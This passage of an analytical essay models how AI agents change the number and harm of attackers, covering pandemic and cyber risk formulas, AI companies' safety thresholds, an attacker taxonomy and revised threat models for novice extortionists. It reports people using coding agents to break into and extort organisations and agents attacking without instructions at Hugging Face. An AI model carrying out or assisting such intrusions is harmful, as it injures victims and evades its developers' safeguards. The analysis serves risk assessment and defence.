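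He says much less about how many of the 30,000 would want to cause a pandemic. He estimates that the world has more than 1,000 "zealots", people who want mass death and whom nobody can deter, but most of them have no relevant training. If zealots are as common among the 30,000 as among the world's eight billion people, the expected number of skilled zealots is about 0.004 if there are 1,000 zealots worldwide, and about 0.04 if there are 10,000.

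Esvelt's worry therefore depends on skill and intent occurring together more often than chance would predict. They have occurred together at least once. Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training, joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme in 1990 and reportedly tried to obtain the Ebola virus. Esvelt thinks that a modern equivalent of the Unabomber would probably seek training in virology. A calculation based on averages greatly understates the risk if even one group recruits an expert, or one fanatic is prepared to study for years.

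AI could remove the need for this coincidence. Suppose an AI system gave 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, the ability and access to make such a virus. At the same average rate, about ten of the 1,000 zealots would be among them, and none would have to recruit an expert or become one. No current system comes close to this. Esvelt's estimate does not include help from AI, so it is best read as a starting point for such calculations.

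### From capable actors to yearly risk

Before Esvelt made his estimate, John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) presented a simple model of what happens when many individuals can each destroy a civilisation. Its two quantities are E, the number of people with that power, and P, the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year.

If E × P is small, it is roughly the chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance that a civilisation survives for t years is about e^(−E × P × t). The median survival time, when that chance falls to one half, is about 0.7/(E × P). Sotos took E to be about 180,000, the number of authors of relevant papers in the medical database PubMed. The table compares that number with Esvelt's 30,000, using two invented values for P.

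| Capable actors (E) | Yearly chance that each one acts (P) | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | One in a billion | About 23,000 years |
| 180,000 | One in a billion | About 3,900 years |
| 30,000 | One in a million | About 23 years |
| 180,000 | One in a million | About 4 years |

The sixfold difference between the two estimates of E matters, but far less than the 1,000-fold difference between the two values of P, one in a million and one in a billion. Nobody has a good way to tell which value of P is closer to the truth. As in the invented population, better information about who is capable leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

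The number of authors overstates E, because most people who publish on biotechnology have no means of ending civilisation. Sotos also assumes that everybody is equally likely to act and that they decide independently. If either assumption is wrong, the formula can misstate the danger. Suppose one of the 180,000 is certain to act this year and the others never would. The average P is then about one in 180,000, and the formula gives a median survival time of roughly eight months and a 37% chance of surviving the year, when the true chance is zero. People don't decide independently if one attack inspires others, or if several people have to work together.

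Even so, the model shows clearly how the three counts differ. E is the number of capable actors, while P combines the share who are willing with the chance that a willing person acts within the year. In the invented population with an agent, E is a million. If 0.1% are willing and one in five of those acts each year, P is 0.02%, and E × P gives 200 attackers a year. An analyst needs only that number when a single attack can end everything, but for computer crime they also have to estimate how much damage 200 attackers do.

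### What more attackers do to the damage

Doubling the number of attackers doesn't necessarily double the harm, as it would if risk were a simple product of independent factors. The other factors change too, partly because attackers share the same targets. Suppose a region has 1,000 poorly defended companies and each attacker breaks into ten of them, chosen at random. Five attackers would reach about 49 different companies, 100 would reach about 634, and 1,000 would reach practically all of them. A 200-fold increase in attackers, from five to 1,000, would therefore produce only about 20 times as many victims.

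A second break-in at the same company can still do damage, but usually less, since the first attacker may already have sold the customer records or locked the files. The number of targets can also grow as attacks become cheaper, so new attackers may find victims that nobody has attacked before.

Attackers also compete for a limited amount of money. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted pointed out that gangs already set ransoms according to what a company can afford, and that a larger demand might put it out of business. Buyers of stolen data have limited budgets too. This helps explain why ransom payments stayed almost level in 2025 while the number of claimed attacks rose by half.

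Failing to collect ransoms reduces attackers' income much more than it reduces the harm to victims. In the scenario with mid-sized companies, Murray and colleagues estimate that a successful attack without AI costs the victim $815,000 on average. Only $165,000 of this is ransom, because only about 30% of victims pay. The other $650,000 is the cost of recovery, including lost business and staff time. Extortionists too incompetent to collect any ransom could therefore still cause about 80% of the usual damage each time they lock a company's files. Some would eventually give up, but their victims would already have paid for recovery.

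Damage can also rise without more attacks. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) says that ransomware and financial fraud hit the cyber insurer's customers about as often in 2025 as before, but that the average cost rose significantly. An analyst who tracked only the number of incidents would have missed this increase in harm. Insured companies aren't typical, though, and the figures don't show how many people were behind the attacks.

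Defenders can further weaken the link between the number of attackers and the damage, since a repair made after one break-in can protect thousands of other companies. This should work particularly well against newcomers who all run the same free agent, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Murray and colleagues leave the defenders' response out of their models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but leaving out the response makes their estimates less reliable for later years. The assumption is safer for old hospital equipment and other devices that hardly anyone updates.

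A small number of attackers also tend to do most of the damage. One argument in the experts' discussion was that the top eight brokers who sell access to victims' networks account for 80% of all listings. Suppose another 100 small brokers share the remaining 20%. If AI brought in 100 more like them, the number of brokers would almost double, but listings would rise by only 20%. In a more extreme case, a single operation stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in late October 2026, according to The Record. That is about seven times the $900 million that Chainalysis expected all ransomware victims to have paid in 2025.

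How much harm newcomers do depends on whether they resemble the eight large brokers or the hundred small ones. Without AI, most would presumably have been small. But the Cairn user's agents broke into over 100 companies in a few weeks, and if other newcomers can do the same, past differences between large and small attackers won't be a good guide to the harm they do. Harm could grow faster than the number of attackers if so many companies needed help at once that the specialists who restore networks couldn't keep up.

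When an attack can spread by itself, the main question is whether anybody succeeds at all, because one successful attacker can harm a huge number of victims. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread like this. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives two examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. The paper notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities might lead to harm, and develops one for worms that destroy data.

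Suppose each willing and capable actor has a 1% chance of releasing a destructive worm in a given year, independently of the others. With five such actors, the chance of at least one release that year is about 5%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. For this kind of attack, an increase from five actors to 100 could therefore raise the risk more than all later growth.

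## What threat models should specify about the attacker

Estimates of how many people will attack now depend more on intent and access than on skill, but many threat models still describe attackers mainly by skill. This matters most for the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, which are meant to trigger extra safeguards. Some thresholds describe a kind of person the model would help, while others describe a task the model could do regardless of who asks.

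### The companies' thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Zhang (2026) surveyed twelve companies' policies in April 2026 in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. At that time, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025. The cyber thresholds in the table come from the collection in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

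| Threshold | Person the model would help | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A "novice" with a basic technical background | Help with a biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Nobody in particular | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody in particular | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a goal alone |
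| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significantly help them to obtain and use a weapon |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a scarce specialist |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Help them cause additional severe harm |
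| Google DeepMind, cyber | Nobody in particular | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

The biology and chemistry section of OpenAI's framework also mentions an expert. Unlike the three cyber thresholds, all the biology thresholds in the table describe people. This fits the contrast the experiments showed between laboratory work and intrusion.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber, however, does imply how much skill an attacker would need. As repeated in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the threshold covers a model that can attack hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". With such a model, anyone who can say what they want would be skilled enough to carry out an attack.

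Models have already passed this threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cyber. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, are also rated Critical for cyber but only High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). When several models on sale are above the top threshold, the threshold can't show which is most dangerous, and much of the risk depends on who can get past the safeguards.

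Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version, 2.2, described AI that could enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks but did not assign that capability a risk level. Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic compliance document sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into tiers.

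The policy is much more specific about new biological and chemical weapons. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model would replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Writing the threshold this way is useful because it separates the skill the team already has from the skill the AI supplies.

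Some smaller or less prominent policies do describe a cyber attacker. Microsoft's refers to low- and medium-skilled actors. The AI company Magic describes a malicious and talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. That description is clear enough to test. It also shows how little we can learn from a skill label, since this student has the budget of a crime syndicate on the OC scale.

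None of the thresholds in the table mentions how many people would want to carry out the attack.

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang developed a more systematic description in a master's project at Tsinghua University. It is mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can't withdraw a model after they publish it and so need to consider attackers beforehand. Zhang argues that two companies may seem to measure the same risk but have different attackers in mind, so their results can't be compared. Several policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

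Zhang's taxonomy has six attributes. Operational infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five each, so the taxonomy allows 12,500 profiles, while the OC scale has five levels.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing AI products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Skill with AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Skill in the kind of attack |
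| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Labour |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Equipment and some kinds of access |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Money |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Time |

Two of the six attributes therefore describe skill, and most of the other four describe resources. None describes intent, because Zhang set out to classify only the capacities that would help an attacker. None describes access to the model either, which makes sense for a model that anyone can download. An insider's access to a laboratory or a company's systems counts as infrastructure.

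Time horizon is closest to intent because it reflects how long an attacker is willing to keep going. Zhang based its tiers partly on a study of terrorism in the United States that had usable dates for 272 cases. About 5% of those cases involved less than a day of planning, and a fifth involved ten days or less. Analysts of difficult attacks could once ignore such impatient attackers, but an agent that works overnight may make a difficult attack possible in the time these attackers are willing to spend.

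Describing an attacker's attributes separately can change how researchers test a model. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with relevant training, a shared university laboratory and several months, but little money. This person doesn't need an AI to explain biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with expertise instead of second-year undergraduates.

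The tiers are harder to apply than they look in the table. Zhang says the researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer products. That description matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang places the researcher one tier higher, among people who run their own models. Two companies could easily score the same person a tier apart.

### Why Anthropic's risk score adds

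Anthropic's risk score applies to people who have already misused a model. It adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact, for a total between 0 and 100. Older formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one is zero.

Guru and colleagues give two cases in which multiplying the factors would hide something important. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread by itself. The score would be zero because the user has no harmful intent, although the model has produced something dangerous. In the second, somebody clearly malicious has built working malware but, as far as Anthropic can tell, hasn't yet used it on anyone. The score would again be zero because there has been no impact.

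Adding suits Anthropic's purpose of deciding which accounts and techniques need attention. It would be a poor way to predict attacks, and Guru and colleagues say their scores don't do that. Singer's multiplication still makes more sense for predicting attacks.

The same analysis provides some evidence about skill. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score and compared it with the remaining components across all 832 banned accounts. The linear correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Removing skill also left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96 and the same top six in the same order.

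The 0.96 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two rankings share every component except skill. If skill supplied a tenth of the variation in the total and were unrelated to the other components, removing it would still leave a correlation of about 0.95. The 0.28 is more informative, but experts may do more damage while needing less help from the model, and because the score counts both, these effects could partly cancel out. The figures are a good reason not to treat skill as a proxy for how worrying a user is, but they don't show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones.

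### Three ways to describe the attacker

One option is to keep skill tiers. Experts still get more from agents on difficult targets, and people still need skill to avoid arrest and to turn a break-in into money. Skill is also easier to measure than intent. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for cyber requires automation, but AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. A threat model with a tier for professionals could account for this.

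But a skill tier is much less informative about what someone can do once an agent does the work, as it did in RAND's follow-up. Skill tiers also leave out intent, so they can describe who could attack but not how many people will.

Threat models can also describe attackers by their intent, resources and access. They should include intent and access, which accounted for most of the uncertainty in the invented population. Analysts can't measure well how many people are willing to attack, but they can sometimes measure changes in that number. For example, they could see that attacks from booters on UK targets stopped rising when the National Crime Agency ran its adverts, without knowing how many teenagers were willing to attack.

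Defenders can control access without knowing people's intent, but intent still affects how much that control reduces attacks. If a company removed access from half of all capable actors at random, the expected number of attacks would halve, whatever share of those actors was willing to attack. In practice, the people who keep access will be more willing on average, because a curious person may give up after one refusal while a determined criminal buys a stolen account. Control over access to a model also tends to be temporary, unlike control over DNA orders.

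An analyst could assume that a willing attacker exists, rather than estimate intent, and ask only what the model can do and who can access it. This approach also covers cases such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody wanted the harm. Anthropic uses a similar approach for known biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model's weights.

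A threat model can reasonably assume that someone with access is willing to attack if enough people have access. Suppose one capable person in 100,000 is willing to carry out a certain attack. A group of 1,000 capable people then has about a 1% chance of including anyone willing, while a group of 300,000 has about a 95% chance. The assumption is therefore sensible for an AI model that anyone can download, but too pessimistic for one that only 1,000 approved researchers can use. Intent still matters in the second case, but a rough estimate is often enough.

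Assuming that a willing attacker exists is almost useless for ordinary crime, because somebody is always willing to commit fraud. A bank needs to know whether it faces ten such people or 10,000. A company that refused to release any model that could help one willing fraudster would probably release no models at all.

What a threat model should specify about the attacker depends on the harm. If one successful attack could be catastrophic, as with a pathogen or a destructive worm, analysts should assume a willing attacker whenever many people have access. For extortion and fraud, they need at least rough estimates of the attacker's intent, resources and access. To cover skill, both kinds of threat model should list what the agent can't yet do for its user, and state the date and AI system the list applies to.

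### A novice who extorts a small firm

Suppose that a few years ago an analyst wrote a threat model about a novice who wants to extort money from a firm with 50 employees. The main entry would have been that the novice can't break in, so the analyst would have rated the threat as low without thinking much about the other entries.

| Field | Before | After | Evidence it now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
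| Skill | None, so the attack fails | None, but can describe a goal to an agent | Trials in which novices run current agents |
| Intent | Left out | Willing to extort a stranger if it takes little effort and seems safe | Changes in attacks after arrests, warnings or price changes |
| Access to AI | Left out | A paid account, stolen credentials or a free model | Tests of safeguards, and how far free models lag behind |
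| Access to the target | Any small firm | Firms whose systems the agent can reach and exploit | Surveys of exposed systems and of how fast firms repair them |
| Resources | Up to $1,000 and a few evenings | The same, but enough for many attempts | Cost per success, including failed attempts |
| What the agent can't do | Left out | Possibly hiding, judging the data and collecting money | Arrests, recovered logs and payment records |
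| Outcome | The firm pays or doesn't | Separate estimates for break-ins, disruption and payments | Data from insurers and companies that help victims |

One case suggests that the old version was out of date by early 2025. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to steal data from organisations and extort them. The campaign reached 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000, though the demands don't show how much anyone paid. The criminal wasn't a complete beginner, since they gave the agent a cover story and preferences about how to operate.

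The same entry in the resources field now means something different. At the Cairn user's prices, $1,000 buys about 20 break-ins. If one in 100 leads to a payment, the novice has about an 18% chance of being paid at least once, and one $20,000 payment would be 20 times what they spent. The real odds may be worse, because breaking into a website is easier than bringing a firm to a halt. Even so, a lack of money probably wouldn't stop this person, but fear of arrest might. The intent field therefore matters much more than it did when the novice couldn't get in.

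Under Zhang's taxonomy, the novice would have the same profile with or without an AI agent. They still have little skill, no colleagues and less than $1,000, and a free agent counts as a publicly available resource. The agent changes only what a person with that profile can do. A profile therefore needs to name the AI system and scaffold as well as the person, or old and new threats will look identical.

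A researcher can measure the cost of a break-in within an afternoon, but finding out how many novices would extort a firm could take years. That number may also change after a few well-publicised arrests or successful extortions.

### Testing, attribution and deterrence

Under the revised threat model, a better trial would give novices a current agent and a target that somebody is defending, with as little coaching as possible. Most of the large trials instead gave people advice or code and measured whether they could use it.

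If an agent can break into a target when given a one-sentence goal, researchers will learn little about that step from a trial with novices, because almost anyone can write the sentence. Such trials are more useful for studying tasks the agent leaves to its user, such as noticing that a reported success is false. Operational security would be a particularly good subject. Researchers could let novices attack a simulated company and then ask professional investigators to identify them from what they left behind.

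Threat models should also specify how many attempts the attacker can make. Zhang asks whether a test should count a success in any of five attempts or in any of 100, which depends on the attacker's time and money. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A company that tested only five times could easily conclude that a novice has little chance, although a novice patient enough to make 100 attempts would probably succeed.

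Agents also make it harder to identify attackers by how sophisticated their attacks are. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago, the range of techniques the median account used might have suggested a well-resourced operation. Several accounts they rated low risk used about twice as many techniques as the median.

Suppose high-quality custom tools used to appear in 90% of state operations and 5% of amateur ones. Finding them would have been strong evidence of a state attacker, because they were 18 times as common in state operations. If agents raise the amateur figure to 60%, the tools are only 1.5 times as common in state operations, and finding them is very weak evidence. Investigators then have to rely more on the choice of victims, where the money goes and the attacker's mistakes. Mistakes may be the best guide to a person's own skill, because an agent can hide gaps in its user's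 knowledge only until something goes wrong.

This affects deterrence between states. A government that threatens to retaliate for an attack has to know who carried it out. If it mistakes a teenager's attack for a rival state's, it may punish a country that did nothing. A state could also make its own operations look like the work of an amateur using a free AI agent.

Individuals become harder to deter as the number of attackers grows, because each is less likely to be caught. If police can arrest 50 attackers a year, each of 500 attackers has about a 10% chance of being caught, but each of 5,000 has only about a 1% chance. The actual drop may be smaller, because agents could help police investigate more cases and novices with poor operational security should be easier to find. But novices are deterred only if they know they are easy to catch, and the beginner who gave his résumé to Claude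 evidently didn't know that.

AI companies could show warnings like the National Crime Agency's to users whose requests they refuse, but nobody can show them to someone who runs a free model at home. When agents attack without instructions, as they did at Hugging Face, the law can put pressure only on whoever runs them.
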